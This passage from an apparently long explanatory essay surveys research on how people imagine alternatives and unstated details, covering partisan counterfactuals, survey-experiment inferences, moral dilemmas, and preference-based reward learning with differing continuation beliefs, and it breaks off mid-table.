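Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments in which they encouraged experts to think through particular "what if" scenarios. Many experts were surprised to find that outcomes they had treated as nearly inevitable seemed less so once they had worked out how something else could have happened. Their first answers had therefore depended partly on their theories and partly on which alternatives they had imagined.

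In one experiment, experts judged how likely a peaceful or a violent ending to the Cuban missile crisis had been at successive points. Some first broke the violent endings down into more specific ones, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and fighting with or without nuclear weapons. These experts judged a violent ending more likely than the others did.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a peaceful ending at 80% and the chance of a violent one at 20%. When asked about four kinds of violent ending separately, she imagines each in some detail and gives them 12%, 9%, 8% and 6%. These add up to 35%, which brings her total to an impossible 115% when the 80% for peace is included. Each ending seems plausible once she has pictured it, and she doesn't lower her other estimates to compensate.

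Tetlock and Lebow therefore thought that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the more likely they are to assign too much probability to too many of them. They concluded that good judgement means weighing the intuitions that come from asking why something happened against those that come from asking how it might not have.

A follow-up question in a survey could have the same effect. Suppose Ines says no to Oslo and a researcher then asks her to describe three ways the move could have gone well. She may then view the move more favourably, but her answer would not show whether she had corrected an oversight or given too much weight to a vivid picture of skiing after work.

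### Partisans and the pandemic

Political loyalty differs from a theory of deterrence in that a partisan usually has a side to defend as well as beliefs, so she may want one answer to be true.

In *Polarized imagination*, Epstude, Effron and Roese (2022) ran four studies with 1,186 Democrats and Republicans to test how political loyalty affects counterfactual thinking. Earlier research had found that people generally prefer thinking about how things could have gone better (upward counterfactuals) to thinking about how they could have gone worse (downward counterfactuals). But partisans were more likely to think of, and agree with, counterfactuals in whichever direction suited their politics.

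In one case, the researchers asked what the COVID-19 situation would have been like if Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Republicans tended to agree that it would have been "a whole lot better", and Democrats that it would have been "a whole lot worse". Both groups presumably wanted fewer people to die, but the question specified only a different president and left them to imagine his advisers, his policies, and how far the public would have followed either.

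Another of the studies looked at blame. People usually blame someone more for a bad event the closer that person came to causing it. Epstude and colleagues asked about disasters that had not happened, such as a catastrophic cyberattack on the banks, and found that closeness increased blame more among a leader's opponents than among his supporters. Opponents also thought the disaster had come closer, but this didn't fully explain the difference in blame. Among people who agreed that a cyberattack had nearly happened under Biden, Trump's supporters still blamed Biden more than Biden's supporters did.

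### Three places where a motive can enter

Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, offer a general explanation of these results. They argue that people can more easily fit imagined alternatives than facts to the conclusion they want, because imagined alternatives don't have to be collected, can't be refuted by rerunning history, and are far more numerous.

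On this account, a motive can affect a moral judgement at three points. The first is content, or what a person imagines. The second is comparison. She can focus on how the imagined case differs from what happened, which Effron and colleagues call contrast, or on how similar it is, which they call assimilation. A near miss can thus count as a disaster avoided or as one that almost happened. The third is weight, or how much she lets the imagined case affect her verdict.

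The first two combine to produce four results, each of which has some experimental support:

| What the person imagines | Dwelling on the difference from reality | Dwelling on the similarity to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Something better | Condemns: people blame a careless person more when they think about how she could have taken more care | Excuses: people judge a lie less harshly when they imagine how it could have been true |
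| Something worse | Excuses: Americans were less outraged by US soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners after considering whether Saddam Hussein would have treated them worse | Condemns: people thought less of a boy who did not cheat on a test if they believed he knew about a hidden camera |

The boy in the last cell did nothing wrong. The observers seem to have imagined that he would have cheated if he had not known about the camera, and then judged him partly for that.

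Political loyalty seems to affect both what people imagine and how much weight they give it. One study concerned television pundits who had criticised Barack Obama for saluting marines while holding a coffee cup. Obama's supporters thought the same pundits would have said nothing if Trump had done it, while Trump's supporters thought they would have criticised him too. In related work, when a journalist had criticised a president they supported, people were more likely to imagine a double standard and more likely to treat it as proof of hypocrisy.

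A factor such as political loyalty changes the scenario only if it changes what people imagine. Two people who agree about how close a cyberattack came but blame Biden differently may be comparing or weighing the same imagined event in different ways. That counts as a value difference, but an odd one, because they have the same opinion of cyberattacks and differ only in how strictly they judge this president. Someone who wanted to learn their values might well prefer to leave that difference out.

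According to Effron and colleagues, people tend to imagine alternatives that respect the laws of nature and are easy to picture, as well as ones that serve a goal. They suggest that someone who wants to blame the other party for a weak economy will probably think about its recent leaders rather than those of long ago. So people's motives seem mostly to influence their choice among alternatives that would come to mind anyway. They end by suggesting that people's ability to condemn or excuse whomever they like may be limited only by their imaginations, which seems too strong given this account.

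The account also leaves out thoughts in which changing the past would not have changed the outcome, which partisans often find useful. For example, "Even if someone else had been president, just as many people would have died" excuses whoever was in office. Effron and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how motives affect such thoughts.

### Telling an honest expectation from a convenient one

The answers about COVID-19 cannot by themselves show that anyone chose a scenario to suit a conclusion. A Democrat who thought Trump had handled the first year of the pandemic badly had reason to expect him to keep doing so, while a Republican who thought he had sped up the vaccines had reason to expect him to do well. Either belief could be wrong, but people who answered according to their beliefs were doing what they were asked to do.

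Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *Calculated Comparisons*, showed that people with no stake in the answer can be led to opposite expectations. In their first study, 240 Americans read about a new virus in Hawaii, Oregon, California, an island in Japan and an island in New Zealand. Only Hawaii introduced a set of measures called Policy A. It did so on the fifth day, and its cases immediately began to fall. Everyone saw a graph of cases in all five places. In one version, cases kept rising in Oregon and California but fell on the other two islands, although none of these four places had done anything.

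To judge whether Policy A worked, participants had to decide what would have happened in Hawaii without it. Hawaii is both an American state and an island, so either the other states or the other islands could serve as a guide. Some participants read that scientists expected the virus to follow a similar path throughout the United States, which gave them reason to think that Hawaii's cases would have kept rising. Others read that scientists expected a similar path among islands, which gave them reason to think that cases would have fallen anyway. The researchers also swapped the labels on the graph for some participants, so that the result would not depend on what people already thought about islands.

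The participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Policy A had caused the fall in cases. Their ratings shifted in opposite directions depending on which comparison the researchers emphasised. Both groups saw the same figures for Hawaii, so they would have given the same answers if they had judged only by the timing of the policy and the fall.

People in this study didn't need a motive to disagree, and the same could be true of people who get their news from different sources. Amemiya and colleagues mention that Trump defended his record by comparing the United States with European countries that had more cases, while ignoring countries that were doing better. A viewer who heard only that comparison would have a sincere belief about what would have happened under another president.

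Their second study, which brought the total to 480 participants, did involve a motive. People imagined that they wanted to persuade others to support or reject a policy, and systematically chose to show them the comparisons that helped their case. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the participants' own beliefs about the virus can't account for the difference. But the study shows only that people know how to choose evidence to persuade others, which is different from fooling themselves.

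In two preregistered experiments with 1,927 Americans, Roese, Mackin and colleagues (2025, *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?*) described catastrophes that had not happened under Trump or Biden, such as a nuclear attack. They presented each catastrophe either as having nearly happened or as a distant possibility. Participants blamed the president more when the catastrophe was said to have nearly happened, and this difference was larger when they were judging the president they opposed.

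In the earlier survey, an opponent of Biden might have blamed him more because she believed the attack had come closer to happening. Here the researchers decided how close it came, and partisans still responded differently, so differing beliefs about closeness cannot fully explain the partisan gap. Roese and colleagues think that people judging a leader they oppose focus on how nearly the catastrophe happened rather than on the fact that it did not.

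Other explanations are possible, because the description specified how close the catastrophe came but not why. An opponent could assume that the president's recklessness nearly caused it, while a supporter could assume that a foreign enemy nearly caused it and the president's firmness prevented it. Both would then be applying the same standard of blame to different stories. Alternatively, a supporter may assign the president almost no blame whether the catastrophe was distant or close, because she does not hold him responsible in either case. An experiment that stated the cause of the near miss as well as its closeness would better distinguish these explanations.

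The clearest evidence for motivated imagination comes from studies that don't involve presidents. In studies described by Effron and colleagues, White students who expected that they might soon appear racist exaggerated how many chances to make racist decisions they had passed up in an earlier task. Dieters who expected to eat cookies exaggerated how unhealthy the foods they had turned down were. In both cases, thinking about how badly they could have behaved seems to have made people feel freer to behave a little worse.

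The dieters had no honest reason to revise their picture of what had been possible earlier, because what they expected to do next could not have changed it. A general theory about cookies would not explain their answers either. But they were excusing themselves, with the temptation close at hand. A partisan answering a survey about Biden gains much less from a convenient answer, although she may care about it more.

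Another way to find out is to give people evidence and see whether they change their minds. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* discusses Americans who blame the other party for the rise in political division after the pandemic. Some think division would not have risen if Trump's followers had trusted the experts, and others think it would not have risen if liberals had reopened schools and businesses sooner. The article suggests giving both sides survey data showing that division grew in most countries, which would make it less likely that one American party was to blame.

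The article proposes this as a way to reduce hostility, but it could also serve as a test. If people blame the other party because of what they believe about causes, the data should weaken both the belief and the blame. If they started from the blame, they may drop one "if only" and find another that still blames the other party. Resisting the data once would not prove bad faith, since someone could reasonably reply that division grew faster in the United States than elsewhere. Stronger evidence would be people accepting such data when it excused their own party and rejecting it when it excused the other.

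Effron and colleagues suggest that people might judge more consistently if they deliberately imagined a range of alternatives, some better than reality and some worse. That could help a partisan who has only ever pictured the alternative that suits her. It could also lead people to inflate probabilities, as Tetlock and Lebow found even among experts, who knew more than most voters. A researcher could limit this by asking people to divide 100 points among the outcomes, so that any points for a new outcome must come from the others. Even then, people would probably give more points to violence if the list had one peaceful ending and four violent ones than if it had one of each.

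## How people fill in or reject the details of a described case

People can picture different situations even when a question describes one in detail. Political scientists, economists and moral psychologists often give every respondent the same short story to supply details that a brief question would leave out. But respondents infer further facts from the ones in the story, assume that their own case would be an exception, and sometimes don't believe what they read.

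### What else people infer from "a democracy"

Democracies seldom fight each other, perhaps partly because their citizens dislike attacking fellow democracies. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested this in a 2013 survey experiment about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and all said whether they would support attacking it.

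If people are less willing to attack the democracy, it's tempting to conclude that they care about democracy. But real democracies are more often rich, European and allied with the United States, so respondents who read the word "democracy" may picture a different kind of country altogether. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out a condition that rules this out. Let Z be the wording a respondent reads (1 for "a democracy", 0 for "not a democracy"), and let B be her background beliefs about such things as the country's region, wealth and alliances. The two wordings are information equivalent if, for every respondent i,

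B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0).

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that each person would hold the same background beliefs whichever version she read. It ensures that the wording caused any average difference in the answers, but the wording may have done so by changing beliefs the researcher never meant to change.

For example, suppose believing a country is a democracy lowers support for an attack by 10 points out of 100, and believing it is an ally lowers support by 20. Suppose also that 60% of people who read "a democracy" assume the country is an ally, compared with 20% of the others. The two groups will then differ by 10 + 20 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 18 points, of which only 10 are due to democracy. If respondents did not care about democracy, the groups would still differ by 8 points.

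The condition compares the same person under two wordings, so different people don't have to imagine the same country. Ines could picture somewhere in Scandinavia and Tomas somewhere in South America, as long as each would still have pictured that place after reading the other label. Dafoe and colleagues think it is generally impossible to make everyone imagine the same scenario, and aim only to keep people within an intended range. An experiment can therefore measure the average effect of democracy correctly without revealing why two respondents disagree.

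Dafoe and colleagues predict which background beliefs will change by assuming that respondents know roughly which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The researcher wants respondents to treat the form of government as an intervention, but they treat it as an observation and infer what else is probably true of the country.

### Three ways to stop the inference

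In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues gave versions of the Tomz and Weeks story to 3,080 Americans and asked them about ten background features of the country, including its region, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that people would be less likely to see these features as results of the present government. In the basic version, the two groups' answers differed significantly on all ten features, in the directions that real-world patterns would suggest.

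The researchers tried three remedies:

| Remedy | What respondents read | Effect on background beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to think abstractly | The situation is general and does not concern a country in the news | Little or none |
| Add details | The country's military strength, trade and alliances | Smaller differences on trade, alliances and closely related features, but large ones on region, wealth, religion, race and oil |
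| Make the form of government an accident | An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who either survives or dies, and if he dies the army takes over | Much smaller differences on most features, including trade and alliances |

Dafoe and colleagues call the last remedy an embedded natural experiment. It works because whether a bullet hits a president in the head or the shoulder has nothing to do with how much oil his country has. Respondents can then imagine a different government without changing what they assume about the country's history.

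All three versions of the story still led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a country they believe to be a democracy. The estimated effect was even slightly larger in the assassination version. The many unintended inferences people made did not explain the original result.

The remedy works less well when people can draw inferences from the accident itself. In another experiment, respondents decided whether to accept a time-consuming promotion at a firm that did or did not subsidise childcare. People may infer that a firm with subsidised childcare is friendly to families in other ways, so in one version the firm allocated free places by lottery. This reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not remove them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that respondents told they had lost the lottery may have inferred that there were few places, perhaps offered for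 publicity, while those told they had won may have inferred that there were many.

An accident can also change something besides the fact of interest. A president who survives a shooting may attract sympathy, which could make people less willing to attack his country. To check this, the researchers wrote a version in which the target was a dictator and his death led to democracy. People were still less willing to attack the democracy, so sympathy for a surviving leader could not explain the result. But both stories concern unstable countries. Respondents thought the first story was much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe, and they might respond differently to a stable Western European country such as Belgium.

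Adding more details can make matters worse. If the story places the country in the Middle East, people can infer more about its religion from the label "democracy" than they could without that detail, because democracy and a Muslim majority go together even less often there than in the world as a whole. Enough added details may also make the country impossible to believe in. Naming a real country fixes many details at once, but when the researchers named Iran in another study, this reduced the unwanted inferences without eliminating them.

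Some facts, such as a person's race, can't be presented as the result of an accident. Christopher DeSante studied whether Americans are less willing to support welfare for Black applicants than for white ones by giving the applicants names such as Latoya and Emily. To separate racial hostility from assumptions about work ethic, he added an assessment of how good a worker each applicant was. Dafoe and colleagues repeated the study and found that the assessment made many of respondents' beliefs about Black and white applicants more similar. But respondents still made different assumptions about whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

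For cases like this, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some respondents information about a possible intermediate belief and withholding it from others. If the gap in responses to Emily and Latoya shrinks when people know the applicants' work records, assumptions about work probably explain part of it. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this method also assumes that the extra information changes only the belief it is meant to change.

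Attributing an event to chance can stop people from revising its causes, but they still have to imagine its consequences. In the Oslo example, the researcher could say that the firm drew a name from a hat and offered that person the post. Tomas would then have no reason to imagine that he had learned Norwegian first, but Ines would still have to imagine whether her husband could find work in Oslo.

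### Paying for a different programme

Economists often ask people what they would pay for something they cannot yet buy. In *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research*, Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2011) used a survey about private programmes that reduce health risks. Respondents who assume a programme would work differently for them than described are saying what they would pay for the altered programme.

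Doubting a stated detail can change what a person's answer implies. Suppose a woman is told that a programme would lower her chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and she says she would pay $500 for it. Economists divide the payment by the reduction in risk to get the "value of a statistical life", here $500 ÷ 0.0001 = $5 million. But if she thinks the programme would help her only half as much, because the disease it targets does not run in her family, she is offering $500 for a reduction of 1 in 20,000, which implies a value of $10 million. If she expects twice the stated benefit, the value is $2.5 million.

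The woman may well be right about her own risk, so she has not necessarily made a mistake. But the economist is wrong to assume that she valued the programme as it was described.

Cameron and colleagues use carefully worded follow-up questions to ask respondents how their own assumptions departed from the description, then control for those departures statistically. This seems better than insisting on the stated facts, because it accounts for people who don't believe them. But the researchers can correct only for departures they ask about, and respondents might invent some departures afterwards to justify their answers.

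### Whether the man would stop the trolley

Moral philosophers usually expect readers to accept whatever a story stipulates. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. Most people say it would be wrong to push him. But in the switch dilemma, most approve of diverting the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five.

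Many researchers take this difference to show that people care about how a death comes about as well as how many people die. But some respondents may simply doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. Suppose Ines cares only about the number of deaths, and thinks the plan would work with probability p. If someone pushes the man, he dies, and the five die too if the plan fails. The expected number of deaths is

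1 + 5 × (1 − p) = 6 − 5p.

If nobody pushes him, five people die. Pushing therefore reduces the expected number of deaths only if its chance of working is greater than 20%. If Ines thinks the chance is 10%, she expects 5.5 deaths from pushing and will say it is wrong. She could still approve of the switch, because she has no particular reason to doubt that a switch would work. Her two answers would look like those of someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a barrier.

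In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested whether such doubts affect people's answers. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each one of four versions of the footbridge story. Depending on the version, a man called Joe could push the workman by hand, push him with a pole, or drop him through a trapdoor using a switch either nearby or some distance away. Participants rated how acceptable the action was on a nine-point scale, then estimated how likely the real outcome was to be as described, worse or better.

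People who thought a worse outcome more likely rated Joe's action as less acceptable, but the relationship was weak. The published test statistics imply that their estimates of that likelihood accounted for just over 1% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. In a second experiment with related stories, the estimates for the "worse" and "as described" outcomes each accounted for about 5%. These percentages are rough because the estimates probably overlap.

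### What remains after controlling for disbelief

Greene and colleagues accounted for these estimates when they compared the four versions. People still considered it less acceptable for Joe to push the workman with a pole than to drop him with a switch beside him. Whether Joe touched the workman or stood near him made no detectable difference. Judgments depended on whether Joe moved him with the force of his own muscles, which the researchers call personal force.

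In the second experiment, personal force mattered only when Joe used it deliberately. In one story, he runs across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and accidentally knocks a man off on the way. People rated this about as acceptable as diverting a trolley. In another, he pushes the man aside on purpose to reach the switch, and people rated this less acceptable. In both stories, the man falls from the same bridge and the same five workmen survive, so doubts about the outcome seem unlikely to explain the difference.

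This is fairly good evidence that disbelief explains only part of people's verdicts, although the researchers may have underestimated how much it explains. They excluded the 31 people, out of 664, who said they couldn't or wouldn't suspend disbelief, and some of those people probably had the strongest doubts. A single percentage is also a crude measure of what somebody expects, so controlling for it may not remove all of the effect of those expectations.

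Greene and colleagues warn, however, that people may have adjusted their estimates to justify a verdict they had already given, which would make disbelief look more important than it was. They also note that a correlation between expectations and verdicts doesn't show that one causes the other.

Later studies also linked moral judgements to how likely people think the outcomes are. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, ran two experiments with dilemmas similar to the switch and footbridge cases. People judged the outcome probabilities differently in the two dilemmas, and those judgements were associated with their moral choices. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018) reports that people's own sense of what is likely affects their judgements even when a story states the outcome. It also suggests that features such as intention may affect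 judgements partly by changing how likely an outcome seems.

If that is right, controlling for expectations could remove some of the effect of intention itself. Whether a researcher should do this depends on the question. A researcher studying why people object to a real push should include people's expectation that it would fail. But to find out whether people object to using a man as a barrier, the researcher has to hold that expectation constant.

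Respondents on both sides of these dilemmas seem to care about probabilities. *Moral Reasoning as Probability Reasoning* found that most people could be sensitive to them, whether they had first chosen to cause harm for the greater good or to let harm happen. In *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2019) varied the number of lives at stake and made outcomes probabilistic. After six studies, they concluded that people are sensitive to expected value but are not consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes. So Ines would be unusual if she cared only about the number of deaths, but people who object to pushing the man may object more strongly if they think he would die for nothing.

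### The brother and sister

People doubted that the plan in the footbridge story would work, and they also doubted that nobody would get hurt in a story made famous by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In Haidt's story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards.

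In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues put this story and others to 31 students at the University of Virginia. At first, 20% said what Julie and Mark did was all right. An interviewer then challenged the students' objections by pointing out that no harm had occurred, but the figure rose only to 32%. Many of the others kept their verdict but could not give a reason. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings, with reasons added afterwards.

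Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have a reason, namely that they did not believe the story. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100, without asking for a moral verdict.

| Claim | Average believability |
|---|---|
| Julie and Mark will keep it secret | 83 |
| They will not do it again | 37 |
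| It will not harm their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of those who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their minds. On average, they gave about two reasons from a list of possible harms before the counterargument and almost none after it. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

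Yet all 21 also said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe the relationship would be unharmed. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, about a third could not explain it. Most of the others said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had assumed they had to answer as if no harm would occur. The students apparently still believed there would be harm, even though the interviewer's insistence had changed what they were willing to say.

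According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and a colleague reported in 2008 that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements or how easily they could be persuaded. This fits Haidt's view that the verdict does not depend on reasons. But it could also mean that a busy person finds it harder to put into words a reason she still has.

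### Disbelief as a reason or an excuse

Of the seven students who did not disapprove, only one doubted that the relationship would be unharmed, but five expected some bad consequence. Someone can therefore expect harm and still think that an action is all right, which suggests a difference in how people value the same scenario. Doubts about the relationship separated the students who disapproved from those who did not much more clearly than expecting a bad consequence did.

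Royzman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third study, with 53 students. Those who doubted that the relationship would survive unharmed were much more likely to disapprove. Disgust predicted disapproval on its own, but not after the researchers controlled for this doubt. Political views still predicted judgments, with liberal students more likely to approve. As with the trolley, disbelief did not explain all of the disagreement.

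The students also had different principles. About 42% thought that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, so they could believe the whole story and still have a reason to condemn Julie and Mark. But when the researchers asked them why, about 70% appealed to bad consequences more generally. Their principle may rest on what they expect to happen if people ignore the norm, which is partly a belief about the world.

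Only 14 of the 53 students believed both that no harm would follow and that harmless violations are acceptable. Four of these had disapproved of Julie and Mark. When interviewed, one changed her verdict, another changed her view of harmless violations, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth still disapproved and could not or would not resolve the contradiction. Royzman and colleagues therefore counted one case of true dumbfounding among the 53 students.

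That figure depends on a strict test, which excludes anyone who expects harm, even if only because she already disapproves. Royzman and colleagues accept that this can happen, and cite research by Kurt Gray and others suggesting that people tend to infer harm quickly and automatically when they think something is wrong. In the third study, students gave their verdict four weeks before they said what they believed about the story, so the verdict could have shaped the belief. Students in the first study gave no verdict beforehand, but they may have disapproved privately.

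A better test would change how believable the story is without making it more harmless. One group could read only that Julie and Mark felt closer afterwards. Another could read that forty years later they were still close friends, each happily married and untroubled by what they had done. If readers of the longer story found the lack of harm easier to believe and disapproved less, doubts about harmlessness would be at least part of the reason for the disapproval. If they believed it and disapproved just as much, Haidt's explanation would look stronger, at least for people who think harmless violations are acceptable.

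## Learning goals from choices when people expect different continuations

Most of the students who condemned Julie and Mark expected harm that the story had ruled out. People who train a machine by choosing between short clips of its behaviour have to imagine even more, because a clip usually stops before the task ends. Their choices can depend on their continuation beliefs, which are what they expect to happen after the clip ends. A learning system that ignores these beliefs may treat people's expectations as their goals.

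### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose a person watches two clips of a robot and picks the better one. Engineers describe each clip as a series of states, such as the robot's position, and the action the robot took in each state. To learn from her choice, they need a model of how she made it. They usually assume that she gives each clip a score and tends to pick the higher one:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

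If the scores are equal, she picks A half the time. If A leads by 3 points, she picks it 95% of the time.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) compare three possible scores. Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and T is the number of steps in the clip.

| Score | Formula | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of r(s, a) over the clip | Only what happens in the clip |
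| Cumulative advantage | Sum of Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) over the clip | How good each decision was |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of r(s, a) over the clip, plus V(s_T) | What happens in the clip and what she expects next |

V\*(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from state s if it always acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for any worse action. Knox and colleagues proposed the same measure with the opposite sign and called it regret.

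In the bootstrapped return, V(s_T) is the future reward the person expects from the last state of the clip. Her estimate can be wrong, and she need not expect the robot to act well.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues use a lottery to distinguish outcomes from decisions. Winning is better than losing when judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a mistake either way when judged by regret.

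### One goal and two maps

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the problem with a robot looking for treasure in a small grid. In a version with made-up numbers, the robot starts second from the left in a row of seven cells, and the treasure is at the right end. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for each step. In clip A, the robot moves one step left. In clip B, it moves two steps right and ends three steps short of the treasure.

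Ines and Tomas both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. Ines assumes the ends of the row are solid walls. Tomas thinks the row wraps round, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. After clip A, Ines thinks the robot is six steps from the treasure and expects a further 10 − 6 = 4 points. Tomas thinks it is one step away and expects 9. After clip B, both expect 7.

| Score and person | Clip A | Clip B | Usual choice |
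|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either person | −1 | −2 | A (73%) |
| Bootstrapped return, Ines | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B (88%) |
| Bootstrapped return, Tomas | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A (95%) |
| Cumulative advantage, Ines | −2 | 0 | B (88%) |
| Cumulative advantage, Tomas | 0 | −3 | A (95%) |

If Ines and Tomas look ahead, they make opposite choices although they have the same goal. This is a pure scenario difference.

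Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices here because both clips start in the same cell and both people expect the robot to continue by the shortest route. But a learning system will draw different conclusions from those choices depending on which of the two it assumes. Suppose the walls are solid, so Tomas is wrong.

A system that assumes partial return has to explain the choices by what happened in the clips. If it attributes them entirely to the reward for each step, it will estimate that reward as −3 points from Tomas's choices and +2 from Ines's.

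A system that assumes cumulative advantage and has the walls in its model will also assume that Tomas knows about them. Moving left would then be a mistake unless there was something good on the left, so the system infers a large reward there.

A system that assumes bootstrapped return can explain Tomas's choice by what he expected, but it needs more than one comparison. Suppose it also shows Ines and Tomas clip C, in which the robot waits for one turn, with the same penalty as a step, and then moves left. Clips A and C end in the same cell, so whatever a person expects from that cell cancels out. Ines and Tomas both pick A over C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 point, the true penalty for a step. In the choice between A and B, Tomas gives A a lead of 3 points. The extra step in B accounts for 1 of those points, so he must think the left-hand cell is worth 2 points more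 than the cell where B ended. By the same reasoning, Ines thinks it is worth 3 points less than B's cell. Together, these comparisons let the system separate their shared goal from their different expectations.

Real people seem to look ahead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rules of a simple driving game and asked them to choose between clips. In each of the four groups that received no advice about how to choose, regret predicted more choices than partial return did, with ranges of 56% to 73% for regret and 49% to 60% for partial return. Marklund and Van Roy also point to a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the partial return model. The reward functions that Christiano's team learned with this model partly reflected rewards that people anticipated, as one would expect if people had looked beyond the clips.

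### What the alignment theorem guarantees

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a person's goals and expectations can be separated under two assumptions. Both concern her preferences between lotteries, which here are probability distributions over endless futures. Nobody can show her an endless future, so the theorem links these preferences to her choices between clips.

1. **Reward representation.** Some reward function describes what she wants. She considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected total reward is at least as high. To compare endless totals, Marklund and Van Roy discount later rewards and then let the discount shrink towards nothing.
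2. **Alignment.** There is some way she imagines the future unfolding, made up of how the robot will act and how the world will respond. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that starts with that clip and continues in the way she imagines.

In the imagined future, how often the robot visits each state in the long run must not depend on where it starts, but that future does not have to be accurate. The condition fails if someone thinks that one clip leaves the robot permanently at the bottom of a stairwell while another leads it to the treasure.

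If both axioms hold, the theorem guarantees that some pair of functions (r, V) ranks all clips by bootstrapped return as the person does. It also guarantees that the reward function r in any such pair ranks the lotteries correctly. Several pairs may fit her choices, but a system can use any of them.

The proof depends on how her beliefs enter the reward function. The total reward over an endless future may be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy measure each reward relative to the long-run average that she expects. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each moment at its goal and 0 elsewhere, and she expects it to reach the goal and stay there. She then expects a long-run average of 1, so the relative reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Someone who expected a different average would subtract a different number, but from every reward alike, so the ranking of endless futures would not change.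 All her other beliefs go into V.

Engineers can therefore combine Tomas's reward function with a better map than his. A robot that learned from Tomas would still go right, because he wanted it to reach the treasure and only misjudged the route.

The guarantee depends on people choosing in the way the model assumes. Marklund and Van Roy also considered what a system would learn from unlimited data if people chose differently. The table shows whether the learned reward function would match the person's goals. In the rows for cumulative advantage, the system knows how the world really works.

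| How the person chooses | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

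Assuming bootstrapped return is the safest option, but it does not help if people judge decisions by a false map. Suppose Tomas sees the robot at the left-hand end try to go further left and bump into the wall. If he chooses by bootstrapped return, he counts the point lost on the wasted step and adds what he expects from the cell where the robot still stands. The system learns that bumping into the wall loses a point. If he chooses by cumulative advantage, he may still think going left was an excellent decision, because it should have led to the treasure. The system would then learn that pushing against the wall is good in itself, and the robot may keep doing it.

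Marklund and Van Roy's method works because clips show outcomes as well as actions. Researchers who infer goals from actions alone have less information and must work out a person's goals and mistakes together, which is harder.

V also depends only on the last state of the clip. If Tomas sees the robot dither in clip C and decides it is badly programmed, he may expect it to do worse from the left-hand cell than he would after clip A. His expectations for the two clips would then not cancel out, even though both end in the same place. Marklund and Van Roy mention a related extension of their model, in which a clip can change what a person believes about the environment.

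The method was tested on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One thought the walls were solid and the other thought the grid wrapped round. The system recovered the same reward function from each person's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to bring its typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when expectations about the future had a larger influence on the choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. The simulated people were programmed to follow the bootstrapped return model, so the experiment shows that the fitting procedure works but doesn't test whether real people choose this way.

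### What happens when people's choices are pooled

The theorem concerns one person, and Marklund and Van Roy fitted their two simulated people separately. But engineers often fit a single reward function to the combined choices of many people. To see what this does when people have different continuation beliefs, suppose that Ines and Tomas in the treasure example each provide half of the choices for every pair of clips.

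| Comparison | Ines picks the first clip | Tomas picks the first clip | Pooled | Lead implied by the pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 12% | 95% | 54% | 0.14 |
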